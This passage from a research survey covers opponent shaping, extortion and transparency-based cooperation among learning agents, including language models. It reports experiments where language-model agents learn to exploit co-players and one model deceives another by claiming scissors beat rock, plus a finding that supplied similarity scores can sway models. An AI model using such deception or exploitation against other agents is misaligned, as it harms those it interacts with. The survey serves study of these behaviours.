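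Hutter also tested Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), the 2018 variant of LOLA. At each step, SOS multiplies the shaping term by a factor between 0 and 1, chosen so that shaping never reverses the direction the agent would take if it only anticipated the co-player's update. The drawback of this limit is that an SOS responder in the ultimatum game never learns to refuse unfair offers.

In the prisoner's dilemma, LOLA and SOS gave similar results. Hutter tried seven values of the assumed learning rate η, from 0.1 to 100. At the lowest value, LOLA agents behaved like naive learners and defected. Near η = 3, almost every pair cooperated. At much higher values, cooperation was less reliable but still the most common outcome. At η = 1, the higher-scoring agent in each pair averaged 29.2 and the other 28.7, close to the 30 that full cooperation yields.

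The agents came close to εGroundedFairBot but didn't match it exactly. Both nearly always cooperated after predicting cooperation, but the agent with the higher payoff often defected when it acted without a prediction. The other agent often cooperated even after predicting defection. Their payoffs also kept fluctuating, which Hutter took as a sign that each was still trying to gain an advantage.

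In this game, randomly initialised learners came to cooperate only when they had both kinds of transparency. The experiment also required more access than LOLA normally does, since the agents could predict each other's actions as well as read parameters and rewards.

### Chicken

Hutter's version of chicken differed from the prisoner's dilemma only in that each agent got −30 instead of 10 if both went straight. Two naive learners always settled into one going straight and the other swerving, which gave them 20 on average. Each would have got 30 if both had swerved.

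Shaping gave each agent a way to push the other into swerving. With exact LOLA, both agents swerving became the most likely outcome at some intermediate values of η. SOS pairs never did significantly better than naive learners. When Hutter switched to the first-order versions, which use the small-step approximation, agents using either method could end up both going straight at high η, each expecting the other to give way. This happened even with SOS, which was designed to prevent such behaviour.

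### Choosing a learning algorithm

Hutter also treated the choice of learner as a game between the agents' principals. Each principal picks an algorithm and a value of η, and after 1,000 steps of learning receives its agent's payoff from one final game. These are the average payoffs when both principals chose LOLA with the same η:

| Assumed learning rate, η | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
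| 1 | 28.8 | 22.5 |
| 3 | 29.8 | 21.2 |
| 10 | 29.0 | 19.9 |
| 30 | 23.9 | 19.7 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, η = 3 was close to the best choice for each of Hutter's principals, whatever the other chose. This made choosing η an easier game than the one their agents played. Neither principal had a reason to choose a higher value than the other, and both did well.

In chicken, η = 3 was again the best choice or statistically tied for best, but here it worked by exploiting the co-player. An agent using it earned 33.0 against a co-player with η = 1, which earned 9.8, and 39.4 against a co-player with η = 10, which earned 1.0. When both principals chose η = 3, each got about 21, hardly more than two naive learners would have got.

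The results were even worse in the tandem game, where each agent wants a high number of its own but a low total. Hutter ran every combination of LOLA and SOS 100 times with η = 0.1. Two SOS agents earned more than two LOLA agents, but a LOLA agent exploited an SOS agent. An SOS agent lowers its number whenever the total is above 1, while a LOLA agent raises its number until the total reaches about 1.31. So when they play each other, the LOLA agent's number keeps rising and the SOS agent's keeps falling.

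Each principal therefore does better with LOLA whatever the other picks, but both would do better if both picked SOS than if both picked LOLA, so the choice of learning algorithm is itself a prisoner's dilemma. If the principals could read each other's choices before training began, they could solve it the way CliqueBot does, by each submitting SOS only if the other does the same, and so keep each other from shaping.

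### One number instead of the source code

AI agents are rarely short programs. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, explain why one neural network can't easily read another. The reader has to take every weight of the other network as input, so it must be larger, and if both are readers, each must be larger than the other. The reader would also have to recognise when different sets of weights encode the same policy.

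Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) asked in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* how little agents need to see of each other to cooperate. In their model, each agent observes only a number that measures how different the two policies are. An agent with threshold θ cooperates if that number is at most θ.

In one example, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each agent observes the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and cooperates if that number is at most its own threshold. If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate. Suppose one principal lowers its agent's threshold to 0.9, which makes the gap 0.1. That agent now cooperates only if the noise is at most 0.8, so it defects 20% of the time. The other agent cooperates if the noise is at most 0.9,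 so it defects 10% of the time. On average, the principal gains 0.2 from its own agent's defections and loses 0.3 from the other's, so lowering the threshold leaves it 0.1 worse off.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that a signal of this kind can support every outcome that gives both players at least what they could guarantee themselves. One bit is enough if the signal suits the outcome. More natural signals, such as one on which identical policies always look the most alike, support fewer outcomes. In symmetric games like the prisoner's dilemma, the best equilibrium with such signals gives both players the same payoff. Principals who read each other's full source code face many more equilibria and have to agree on one.

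The researchers also tested whether neural networks could learn this. They built a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means reproducing a complicated function. Each player gets −1 if both fully cooperate and −5 if both fully defect. Two networks took turns learning the best response to each other. In 26 runs from random starting points, the networks generally ended up in mutual defection.

In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against both copies of itself and random networks, which taught it to cooperate with its copies and defect against the random networks. Cooperation was nearly complete after this first stage but then declined. Of these pairs, 26 settled into partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all the runs was about −2.8.

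Neither stage differentiates through the co-player's learning. LOLA could also learn to cooperate in this game, but less reliably. The comparison isn't quite even, because the first stage trains the networks to treat copies and strangers differently, whereas LOLA has to learn to do so without that training.

### Cooperation as transparency rises

In their November 2026 model, Duclaux and colleagues varied how much information a program receives about its opponent. Each program receives a signal that narrows down which program it faces. The transparency level t is the share of the program's uncertainty about its opponent that the signal removes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it, identifying the exact program). A second parameter, caution, is the minimum probability a program must assign to facing an opponent it would cooperate with before it cooperates.

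The researchers used a library of eight programs, including a version of FairBot with a limit on proof length. Each program received a payoff of 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. At full transparency, the equilibria fell into three groups, one with full cooperation, one with full defection, and one in which both programs cooperated 11 times out of 18. FairBot was the only program that appeared in every fully cooperative equilibrium, always with a probability of at least 1/9. They also simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common. At full transparency, every population ended in full cooperation.

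At partial transparency, cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency (t) increased. With a caution of 0.8 and a signal based on how the programs behave, every equilibrium at t = 0.47 was mutual defection. At t = 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. With a caution of 0.5, the threshold fell to 0.14, or 0.07 for a signal based on code similarity. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency to cooperate.

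The exact thresholds depend on the eight programs chosen. Two pairings also depend on an unsolved problem about proof length, and the thresholds assume one answer to it. Under the other answer, there is no single threshold, but high transparency still leads to full cooperation.

A more general theorem in the same paper assumes that each player could replace its program with one that acts differently but sends the co-player the same signal. The pure equilibria then lead to exactly the same outcomes as if the programs saw nothing, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. Information about a co-player can therefore support cooperation only if the co-player can't change its behaviour without changing the information.

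### Telling language models how similar they are

By that standard, many signals that real agents could exchange are worthless, but language models may respond to them anyway. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, telling each model how similar it was to its co-player. The similarity score ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, and each model made ten decisions at each level.

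When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six of the nine models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always defected at a similarity score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80%, in seven decisions out of ten, and not at all at 100%.

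The models' written reasoning shows why they differed. Many treated the score as the chance that the co-player would make the same choice, so they took their own decision to cooperate as evidence that the co-player would cooperate too. This is evidential decision theory. GPT-5.4 mini tended to follow causal decision theory, which counts only what a choice causes, so it defected even against a supposedly identical co-player.

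In Oesterheld and colleagues' model, a principal who makes their agent more likely to defect also changes the score that the other agent sees. Kundu and colleagues fixed the score before the models decided, so a model could defect without affecting it, as in Duclaux and colleagues' theorem. The cooperation that Kundu and colleagues observed depends on how these models reason, and a co-player that reasons differently could exploit it.

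The source of the score also had little effect on the models' decisions. Kundu and colleagues told five of them that the score measured agreement on a particular test, such as moral dilemmas or coin tosses. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 identified agreement on random tosses as meaningless, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. Anyone who can supply the score can therefore get some models to cooperate.

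The researchers then measured the models' actual similarity and had them play each other, with payoffs between 1 (all defect) and 2 (all cooperate). When the similarity scores were based on agreement over moral questions, the average payoff was 1.73. On a very hard knowledge test, the models gave different answers, their scores were low, and the average payoff was 1.02. When the models read each other's answers and explanations on the same test and judged the similarity themselves, the average rose to 1.62. They had rated each other as similar despite giving different answers.

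### Language models that write programs

Language models can also read and write the kind of program that Tennenholtz had in mind. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models understand such code. They collected 239 strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma and asked the models whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the code had no comments or informative class names, and 84% of the time after the researchers scrambled every name.

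They then had agents built on the model Kimi K2 write Python programs to play each other in the iterated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game. Each program received the other's code as input. After ten rounds, each agent saw the other's program and wrote a new one, and this continued for ten versions. Some agents had instructions only to maximise their payoff, while others also had to either avoid deception or use it.

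The programs examined each other's code most in the first version and much less after that. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, they also became simpler, moving towards variants of tit-for-tat. The agents still paid attention to each other, and a language-model judge classified only 9.9% of the later programs as unrelated to the co-player's previous program. The agents had shifted from writing programs that read code during play to reading the code themselves between versions.

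This makes the experiment more like two learners taking turns than like program equilibrium. The language model is the learning rule, and each rewrite is an update. An agent could in principle write a program to influence its co-player's next version. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner measured how programs responded to earlier ones, but not whether any agent steered its co-player's rewriting.

Their results also don't show whether reading code produces cooperation in a one-shot game, because both of their games have many moves, so agents can reciprocate without reading any code. When the researchers simulated competition between the three kinds of agent, the pure payoff-maximisers took over in the Coin Game. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones.

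Lin and colleagues had a language model improve each agent's program in response to the other's code. Their agents quickly found the best outcome in three small coordination games but were unstable in a harder foraging task. All four games reward both agents for the same outcomes, so neither agent had an incentive to defect.

### What is left for shaping

If two agents disclosed their parameters, rewards and learning rules to each other, they could use LOLA. In a prisoner's dilemma, though, their owners would have little need for it, because they could submit programs that read each other's decision rules and cooperate from the first game. This is simpler than gradient-based shaping and doesn't require disclosing rewards or learning rules.

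Shaping could still help agents find a cooperative policy. Hutter's LOLA agents found one and kept it, while the naive learners did neither, even though one was available to them. But people can write such a policy directly, and Oesterheld and colleagues' networks learned to cooperate after suitable preparation. More information also doesn't always help learners. In the 2026 experiments on in-context co-player inference, agents that were told whom they faced ended up defecting.

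Transparency and shaping also differ in who needs access to whom. A program equilibrium that sustains cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma requires each program to respond to the other, so both sides need some access. A shaping agent needs access in only one direction, and its co-player may not know that anyone is shaping it. Shaping has the most to add when access is one-way, but the co-player is also least protected then. When M-FOS played naive learners in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, it left them worse off than mutual defection would have.

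## Why mutual shaping produces reciprocity

Shaping agents exploit naive learners but often cooperate with each other. Meulemans and colleagues argue that both results have the same cause. In their account, an agent first learns to extort co-players that adapt to it, and two agents that have learned to do this then push each other towards cooperation.

They used the same prisoner's dilemma as Foerster and colleagues, but with two points added to every payoff so that mutual defection gives zero.

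| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 1 for each | −1 for the agent, 2 for the co-player |
| **Agent defects** | 2 for the agent, −1 for the co-player | 0 for each |

As before, cooperating costs an agent 1 point and gives its co-player 2.

### Extortion in numbers

Press and Dyson discovered extortion strategies in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (2012). These strategies let one player fix, in its own favour, the ratio between the two players' long-run gains over mutual defection. The co-player can change the size of the gains but not the ratio.

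At these payoffs, an extorter can gain three times as much as its co-player by always defecting after the co-player defects and cooperating with probability 5/7 after the co-player cooperates. If the co-player cooperates in every round, the extorter cooperates five times in seven rounds on average. Over those rounds, the co-player receives 10 points and loses 7, for a net gain of 3. The extorter receives 14 and loses 5, for a net gain of 9. If both had cooperated throughout, each would have gained 7.

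If the co-player cooperates only half the time, both players' gains halve, and if it always defects, both get nothing. The co-player therefore does best by cooperating in every round, even though the extorter takes three quarters of the total. Replacing 5/7 with 1 turns the rule into tit-for-tat. The extorter has to keep this number above 1/2, because otherwise the co-player would gain nothing by cooperating.

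Press and Dyson simulated a co-player that climbs its own payoff gradient against an extorter demanding a ratio of five to one. The co-player ended up cooperating fully in all ten runs they showed, although they didn't prove that this always happens. They contrasted it with a co-player that realises the extorter might change its strategy. That co-player faces an ultimatum game, in which it can refuse to cooperate in the hope of a better offer, though refusing lowers both players' payoffs. Refusing is pointless if the extorter's strategy is fixed, just as it was for the responder facing a proposer that had stopped learning.

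### From extortion to cooperation

Meulemans and colleagues' account has three steps:

1. A learning-aware agent, meaning one that takes its co-player's learning into account, learns to extort naive learners.
2. When two such agents meet, each one's extortion gives the other a reason to cooperate.
3. A mixed population of naive and learning-aware agents keeps both pressures going.

They tested the account with exact gradients and policies made up of five probabilities. In the first experiment, the learning-aware agent maximised its total return over a series of updates by a naive learner. It learned to extort, even when it started by always defecting. Press and Dyson's formula fitted the policies from 64 runs well, but not random policies.

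They then trained two of these extorters against each other. Two extorters that keep their strategies fixed get nothing from each other. If each cooperates with probability 5/7 after the other cooperates, and never otherwise, the rate of cooperation falls by two sevenths every round until it dies out. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2013) point out in *Evolution of extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma games* that a player surrounded by extorters therefore does better by cooperating. For example, if one of the two starts cooperating after a fifth of the other's defections, its own average payoff rises from 0 to about 0.14 per round and the other's rises to about 0.41. Each has this incentive, and in the experiment both learned to cooperate.

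When two learning-aware agents met in these experiments, each followed the ordinary gradient of its own return without looking ahead, as a naive learner does. They cooperated because each had already learned, by playing against naive learners, a policy that rewards cooperation. Meulemans and colleagues think this also explains why M-FOS agents cooperated with each other after a training schedule that gradually replaced naive co-players with copies of the agent.

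Extorters that train only against each other might stop reciprocating. Hutter's naive learners started near a reciprocal policy and lost it by becoming too forgiving. Continued games against naive learners should counteract this, because an agent that forgives every defection can't extort anyone.

In the third experiment, agents trained against a mixture of naive and learning-aware co-players. Over 32 runs, these mixed populations cooperated robustly, while populations of only learning-aware agents remained in mutual defection. Learning-aware agents used ordinary gradients against each other, so those trained only with each other were in effect naive learners.

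Mutual defection isn't an equilibrium in the mixed population. An unconditional defector would gain by sometimes cooperating after its co-player had cooperated, because naive learners would then learn to cooperate more. Agents that started close to unconditional defection soon learned to do this. Shaping naive learners gives an agent no reason to cooperate first, so cooperation in the opening round came only later, when it appeared quite suddenly.

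Tit-for-tat isn't an equilibrium in this population either. Agents that started with it moved to policies that changed naive learners faster, though they still cooperated fully with each other.

Hilbe and colleagues found a similar role for extortion in a model with no gradients, where players copy successful strategies. A population of unconditional defectors and "win-stay, lose-shift" players, who repeat a move after a good payoff and switch after a bad one, spent most of its time defecting. When the researchers added extorters, win-stay, lose-shift took over if the population was large enough. The extorters helped cooperation start but never became the most common strategy.

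They also modelled two separate populations that played against each other. The population that adapted more slowly came to extort the faster one, and neither could extort the other when they adapted at the same speed. Meulemans and colleagues' learning-aware agents also adapt more slowly than their opponents, since they update only after a naive learner has updated many times.

### Why LOLA agents cooperate

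LOLA agents can learn to cooperate without any naive learners in the population, because each agent simulates one. The simulated learner starts from the co-player's actual parameters, so after one or two simulated steps it still acts much like the real co-player, which is itself a shaping agent. Meulemans and colleagues argue that LOLA therefore combines the incentive to shape a naive learner with the incentive to cooperate with another shaper.

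The balance depends on how far the simulated learner moves. Suppose a co-player always cooperates when the agent does and forgives some share of its defections. The agent's average payoff per round is then as follows.

| Share of defections forgiven | Agent extorts, using the 5/7 rule | Agent plays tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.60 | 1 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1 |
| 80% | 1.20 | 1 |
| 100% | 1.29 | 1 |

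If the co-player forgives only 20% of defections, the agent does better by being fair. *Outlearning extortioners* (Chen and Fu, 2023) describes several classes of such "unbending" strategies. An extorter that maximises its own payoff against a fixed player using one of these strategies ends up offering an even split.

Extortion makes a naive learner cooperate more in every situation, including after defections. Each additional look-ahead step therefore moves the simulated co-player further down the table, where extortion earns a higher reward, but the real co-player's policy hasn't changed. If both agents look many steps ahead, both try to extort a co-player that isn't giving in, and both do badly.

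Meulemans and colleagues tested this by varying the number of look-ahead steps from 1 to 20, with 64 runs for each setting. They used LOLA-DICE, a 2018 version of LOLA that can differentiate through several simulated steps. Agents that looked only a few steps ahead cooperated, while those that looked many steps ahead earned low rewards.

The researchers then froze a policy from the 20-step runs and trained a new naive learner against it. The policy extorted the learner into unfair cooperation, so the low rewards had come from the two LOLA agents trying to extort each other, not from unconditional defection.

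The account also suggests that adding back the incentive to cooperate with the real co-player would restore cooperation. The researchers did this by mixing LOLA's gradient with the agent's ordinary gradient, calculated against the co-player's current policy, and cooperation returned. The ordinary gradient made up 25% of the mixture at 3 steps, 40% at 10 and 60% at 20. At 1 or 2 steps, LOLA agents cooperated without it.

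In LOLA, the co-player's true parameters help the agent predict the co-player's next learning step and keep the agent's simulation close to the shaping agent it is actually playing. An agent that instead simulated naive learners from random starting points would have only the incentive to extort.

A larger assumed learning rate also moves the simulated co-player further. This may be why cooperation in Hutter's prisoner's dilemma became less reliable at high values of η.

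### Learning-aware gradients without white-box access

The experiments so far needed exact gradients and the co-player's parameters. Meulemans and colleagues also developed COALA-PG (co-agent learning-aware policy gradients), which needs neither the co-player's parameters nor second derivatives. Like Shaper, it learns from repeated trials against restarted co-players, using a single network that retains information from earlier episodes of a trial.

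COALA-PG differs from M-FOS in how it gives credit to each action. A naive learner usually plays a batch of games in parallel and then makes one update based on all of them. An action in one game has only a small effect on that update, but the updated policy then plays in every game. With B parallel games, COALA-PG credits each action with

(1/B) × (the agent's remaining reward in this game's current episode) + (its average reward over all B games in later episodes).

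M-FOS's training rule leaves out the first 1/B. With 16 parallel games, as in the prisoner's dilemma experiments, the rule gives the current episode 16 times too much weight relative to later ones. The benefit of shaping appears only in later episodes, so that benefit has little influence on what the agent learns.

The researchers proved that COALA-PG can estimate a gradient very similar to LOLA's if the agent remembers only the current episode and the naive learners start from the other agents' current parameters. COALA-PG estimates the effect of shaping from sampled play instead of differentiating through the co-player's update. They note that LOLA's derivatives can provide more detailed information when LOLA's model of the co-player is accurate, but can do harm when the model is wrong.

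In the prisoner's dilemma, each trial consisted of 20 episodes of 10 rounds. Agents that trained only against naive learners first led the learners to defect less, then exploited them towards the end of the trial. These agents earned considerably more than agents trained with M-FOS's rule, which defected from the beginning.

The researchers then trained a group of four learning-aware agents, with a 75% chance that each co-player would be naive. The agents had to work out from play whether each co-player was naive. With COALA-PG, they learned to extort naive learners and cooperate with each other. Agents with the same network but trained with M-FOS's rule ended up defecting, and so did COALA-PG agents when the researchers removed the naive learners.

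When a COALA-PG agent trained with an M-FOS agent in a mixture that still included naive learners, both cooperated and averaged about 0.85 per round, where full cooperation earns 1. So one agent that shapes effectively can be enough to get a less capable learner to cooperate.

The researchers didn't test COALA-PG against LOLA because they considered the comparison unfair. A LOLA agent learns as quickly as a naive learner, so a COALA-PG agent could watch it learn from start to finish many times, while the LOLA agent would never see the COALA-PG agent update. They expected COALA-PG to extort LOLA much as it extorts naive learners. In practice, whether an agent counts as naive or learning-aware depends on how quickly its co-player learns.

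### Sharing the work in CleanUp-lite

The researchers also tested COALA-PG in CleanUp-lite, where cooperation takes a sequence of moves. Two agents move around a grid of 20 squares, with an orchard along one side and a river along the other. An agent earns 1 point for each apple it picks, but apples grow more slowly as dirt builds up in the river, and stop growing once there are three patches of dirt. Cleaning earns nothing, so each agent does better if the other cleans. An agent can also "zap" its co-player, which usually freezes it for five steps.

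COALA-PG agents led naive learners to zap less and do more of the cleaning. The naive learners did more than their share of the work but still earned more than they did with agents trained by the other methods. When COALA-PG agents played each other, they zapped less, divided the cleaning more evenly and earned more than agents trained with M-FOS's rule. These results come from only five runs per method.

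In the mixed-population experiment, the naive learners started as copies of the learning-aware agents because naive learners would have learned too slowly from scratch.

### Learning to cooperate within a single game

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, which several of the same Google researchers published in February 2026, removes the naive learners as well. In its experiments, one network does both kinds of learning. It adapts to its co-player during a game using its memory (in-context learning), and its weights change more slowly between games. Other agents can extort it because it adapts quickly, and it can learn to extort them through the slower weight updates.

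The agents played a 100-round prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before. They played half of their games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy defined by five cooperation probabilities, each drawn at random between 0 and 1. The agents were not told which kind of co-player they faced, so they had to infer it from the co-player's moves.

The researchers tried two training methods. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that treats the other agent as part of the environment. Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), which they introduced, trains a network to predict actions, observations and rewards. Before each move, the agent uses this network to simulate 15 rounds ahead, then favours the action with the higher predicted return. Across 10 runs, agents in the mixed pool learned to cooperate with each other under both methods.

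The researchers also tested each link in the explanation separately:

1. They trained an agent only against the random fixed strategies. It learned to recognise a strategy during the game and switch to the best reply.
2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it by exploiting its tendency to adapt.
3. They trained two of these extorters together. Each drew the other into cooperating more during a game, and the weight updates then reinforced this.

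The second step worked better with A2C than with PPI. The extorter earned about 1.25 per round with A2C, more than it would have earned from mutual cooperation, and about 0.9 with PPI. The third step was less reliable with A2C. The agents moved towards cooperation at first, but in some runs they later went back to defecting, which the researchers attributed to unstable training.

Partway through training, the agents from the mixed pool began each game by trying to extort other learners, and cooperation rose as the game went on. They mostly defected when they recognised a fixed strategy that didn't reciprocate.

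### When knowing the co-player hurts

Two further experiments changed the mixed-pool setup. In the first, agents trained only against another learner. For PPI, the researchers also replaced the network's pretraining games, which had been between random fixed strategies, with random sequences of moves. In the second, they kept the mixed pool but told each agent at the start of a game whom it faced. An agent facing a fixed strategy received all of that strategy's action probabilities, while an agent facing a learner received a row of zeros.

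| Co-players in training | Agent told whom it faces? | Result between learners |
|---|---|---|
| Half learners, half random fixed strategies | No | Cooperation |
| Another learner only | No | Defection |
| Half learners, half random fixed strategies | Yes | Defection |

Without the varied pool, agents had no reason to learn to adapt during a game. Telling them whom they faced had much the same effect. An agent that knows its opponent's fixed strategy can choose the best reply without observing any play, and the row of zeros lets it learn a separate way of playing against learners. Its training against learners is then hardly different from training against learners alone.

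In a game, extra information can leave everyone worse off, because it can change how an agent behaves and how other agents respond. A single decision-maker doesn't face this risk if it can ignore the information. Each agent in this experiment could benefit from knowing the fixed strategies. But once it no longer needed to adapt to its co-player's moves, other learners had nothing to gain by drawing it into cooperation.

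In the experiment, agents received the full policies of co-players that never learned. For co-players that did learn, they received neither the parameters nor the learning rule, which LOLA uses. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that more information about a co-player always helps, but it doesn't settle whether white-box access to a learner helps or harms.

Knowing what they were playing against may also have made people easier to extort. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, a 2016 study, people played against computer strategies. The extortionate strategy earned more than a generous one when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. That would fit Press and Dyson's argument, since there is little point in holding out for a better offer from a program that won't change.

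The 2026 result comes from one game with two possible moves, played by networks with 128 hidden units. The researchers suggest that the approach could scale to large models, which already learn in context and train on varied data, but they didn't test any. This evidence is much narrower than VentureBeat's claim that the result proves developers can build advanced cooperative multi-agent systems with standard training techniques.

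They also designed the population to make adaptation worthwhile. The fixed strategies varied widely, and 100 rounds gave an agent enough time to recognise one and benefit from it. If every fixed strategy had been unconditional defection, an agent could have done best against them by always defecting, without adapting.

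## What the results show about advanced AI agents

Shaping experiments could support several claims about cooperation, and some of these claims need much stronger evidence than others.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Self-interested learners can reach reciprocity | One clear example |
| A particular mechanism, such as mutual extortion, produces the reciprocity | Experiments in which cooperation disappears when researchers remove the mechanism |
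| Advanced agents acting for different principals will reciprocate | Results that would be unlikely if they weren't going to |

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that researchers had seen independently trained agents defect continuously, so they were surprised when LOLA agents rediscovered tit-for-tat.

The evidence about what produces cooperation is also fairly good, at least for small games. Cooperation disappeared when agents trained only against others of their own kind, both in Meulemans and colleagues' experiments and in the later ones on in-context inference.

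The forecast about advanced agents is harder to support. A result is evidence for it only if the result would have been less likely had the forecast been false. LOLA's success depended on one update rule and one game, and it would have happened regardless of how companies later train advanced agents. Suppose someone gives the forecast a 50% chance, and thinks an experiment like LOLA's had a 95% chance of succeeding if the forecast is true and 90% if it is false. The success should raise their estimate only to about 51%.

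Now suppose that agents from rival companies, trained for ordinary commercial work, reciprocated with unfamiliar co-players even though each could have gained in the short run by defecting. If this result had a 60% chance when the forecast is true and a 15% chance when it is false, the estimated probability of the forecast should rise from 50% to 80%. These percentages are invented to illustrate how a striking experiment can be weak evidence for a forecast.

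### A language model that learned to exploit

Some tests have used language models, which are closer to advanced AI agents. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* introduced ShapeLLM, a model-free method in which the shaping model reads a running count of outcomes. In its experiments with gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model from Google, the naive learner updated its weights after every episode of 20 rounds and the shaper after every five episodes.

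In the prisoner's dilemma, each player received 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one player defected, the defector received 4 and the other player received 0. The table lists average payoffs per round after training, with five runs for each shaping experiment.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its naive co-player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
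| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

A payoff of 3.96 means that the shaper defected almost all the time while its co-player cooperated. This goes beyond extortion. A co-player can guarantee itself at least 1 per round by always defecting, so any strategy that makes cooperation its best reply must leave it at least that much, which limits the shaper to about 3.67. The shaper earned more because the co-player had learned to cooperate against its own interest. During training, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady long enough to keep the co-player cooperating, and finally cut it again.

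The co-player's starting point made little difference. Naive learners that began by cooperating about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time ended up with 0.01 to 0.07 per round. The shaper's extra information doesn't explain the result either. When the researchers gave one of two naive learners a count of the outcomes in the current episode, both still ended up defecting.

The stag hunt result is more encouraging. Nine in ten pairs of naive learners settled on hare, whereas every pair with a shaper settled on stag. This isn't about reciprocity, though. The difficulty is getting both players to start hunting stag. Once they do, neither has a reason to stop, because each gets 4 and a player who switches to hare gets only 3.

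In the prisoner's dilemma, the players cooperated only after the researchers changed the shaper's payoffs. They raised its reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, which is more than the 4 it could get by exploiting a cooperator. The co-player kept its original payoffs and learned to cooperate. A shaper that gains most from mutual cooperation can therefore get a self-interested learner to cooperate, but the same method led to exploitation under the ordinary payoffs. The researchers also considered rewarding the shaper with the two players' combined payoff, but this moved the equilibrium to one in which the shaper cooperates and the co-player defects.

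All these experiments paired a shaper with a naive learner. They don't test whether two language models that both shape would end up cooperating, as two LOLA agents do.

### Training language models to reciprocate

Piche and colleagues had both players learn by the same method in three games of ten rounds each. One was a prisoner's dilemma with the actions labelled A and B, so that models would be less likely to recognise it from their training data. In another, the players divided hats, books and balls whose values to each player were public.

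The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds private information and conversation. Each player has a private rock-paper-scissors hand, and the hands determine which player values the ten coins at 10 points each and which values them at 1 point each. Each player sends a message and then claims a number of coins. If the claims exceed ten, the game scales them down in proportion. Both players see the hands and the claims before the next round.

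If both players always claim every coin, each gets five. Five coins are worth 50 points to one player and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5. If they leave all the coins to whoever values them more, the average is 50.

Piche and colleagues first used ordinary reinforcement learning, rewarding each model only for its own score. Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all became greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model initially averaged more than the greedy payoff but lost that advantage during training. In Trust-and-Split, the models told each other the truth about their hands and then claimed every coin.

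The researchers then trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with Advantage Alignment, which adds a term that favours reciprocity. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents averaged 2.96 out of a possible 3 points per round, compared with 1.0 without that term. The next table gives average points per round in the other games, over eight training runs. In the item game, the cooperators and greedy agents followed fixed rules. In Trust-and-Split, they were models trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, with cooperators trained on the combined score and greedy agents on their own score.

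| First agent and second agent | Dividing items | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Advantage Alignment and Advantage Alignment | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperator | 134 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |
| Cooperator and greedy | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |

Advantage Alignment agents lost very little to greedy agents, while unconditional cooperators lost heavily. But the Advantage Alignment agents also took some advantage of the cooperators. Telling an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but didn't produce robust cooperation in the other two games.

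Piche and colleagues also trained new agents to get as much as they could from a fixed co-player. After about 50 training steps in Trust-and-Split, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort. It sometimes told the larger model, which went along with it, that scissors beat rock. The same approach worked against GPT-5 nano, which outsiders can reach only through an API, in a single run that cost about $300 in fees. When the fixed co-player was an Advantage Alignment agent, the new agents learned to cooperate.

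Like the original method, this version needed the co-player's advantages during training but not afterwards. Training was also unreliable. Two of the eight Trust-and-Split runs ended in greed, and if those two averaged 27.5 points, the other six averaged about 46. With the same settings on a different model, Olmo 3 7B, all three runs broke down after roughly 400 steps and produced malformed text.

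Variety among co-players mattered here too. When the agents no longer trained against earlier versions of themselves, their payoff in the item game fell back to what greedy play earns.

For each game, the researchers chose the smallest weight on the extra term that reliably moved training away from greed. That is a sensible way to develop a method, but it makes the cooperation poor evidence of what agents would learn if nobody were trying to produce it. The runs with ordinary reinforcement learning are better evidence, and they ended in greed. Even those runs differ from commercial practice, because the models trained only on the payoffs of one game.

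### Why the results might count

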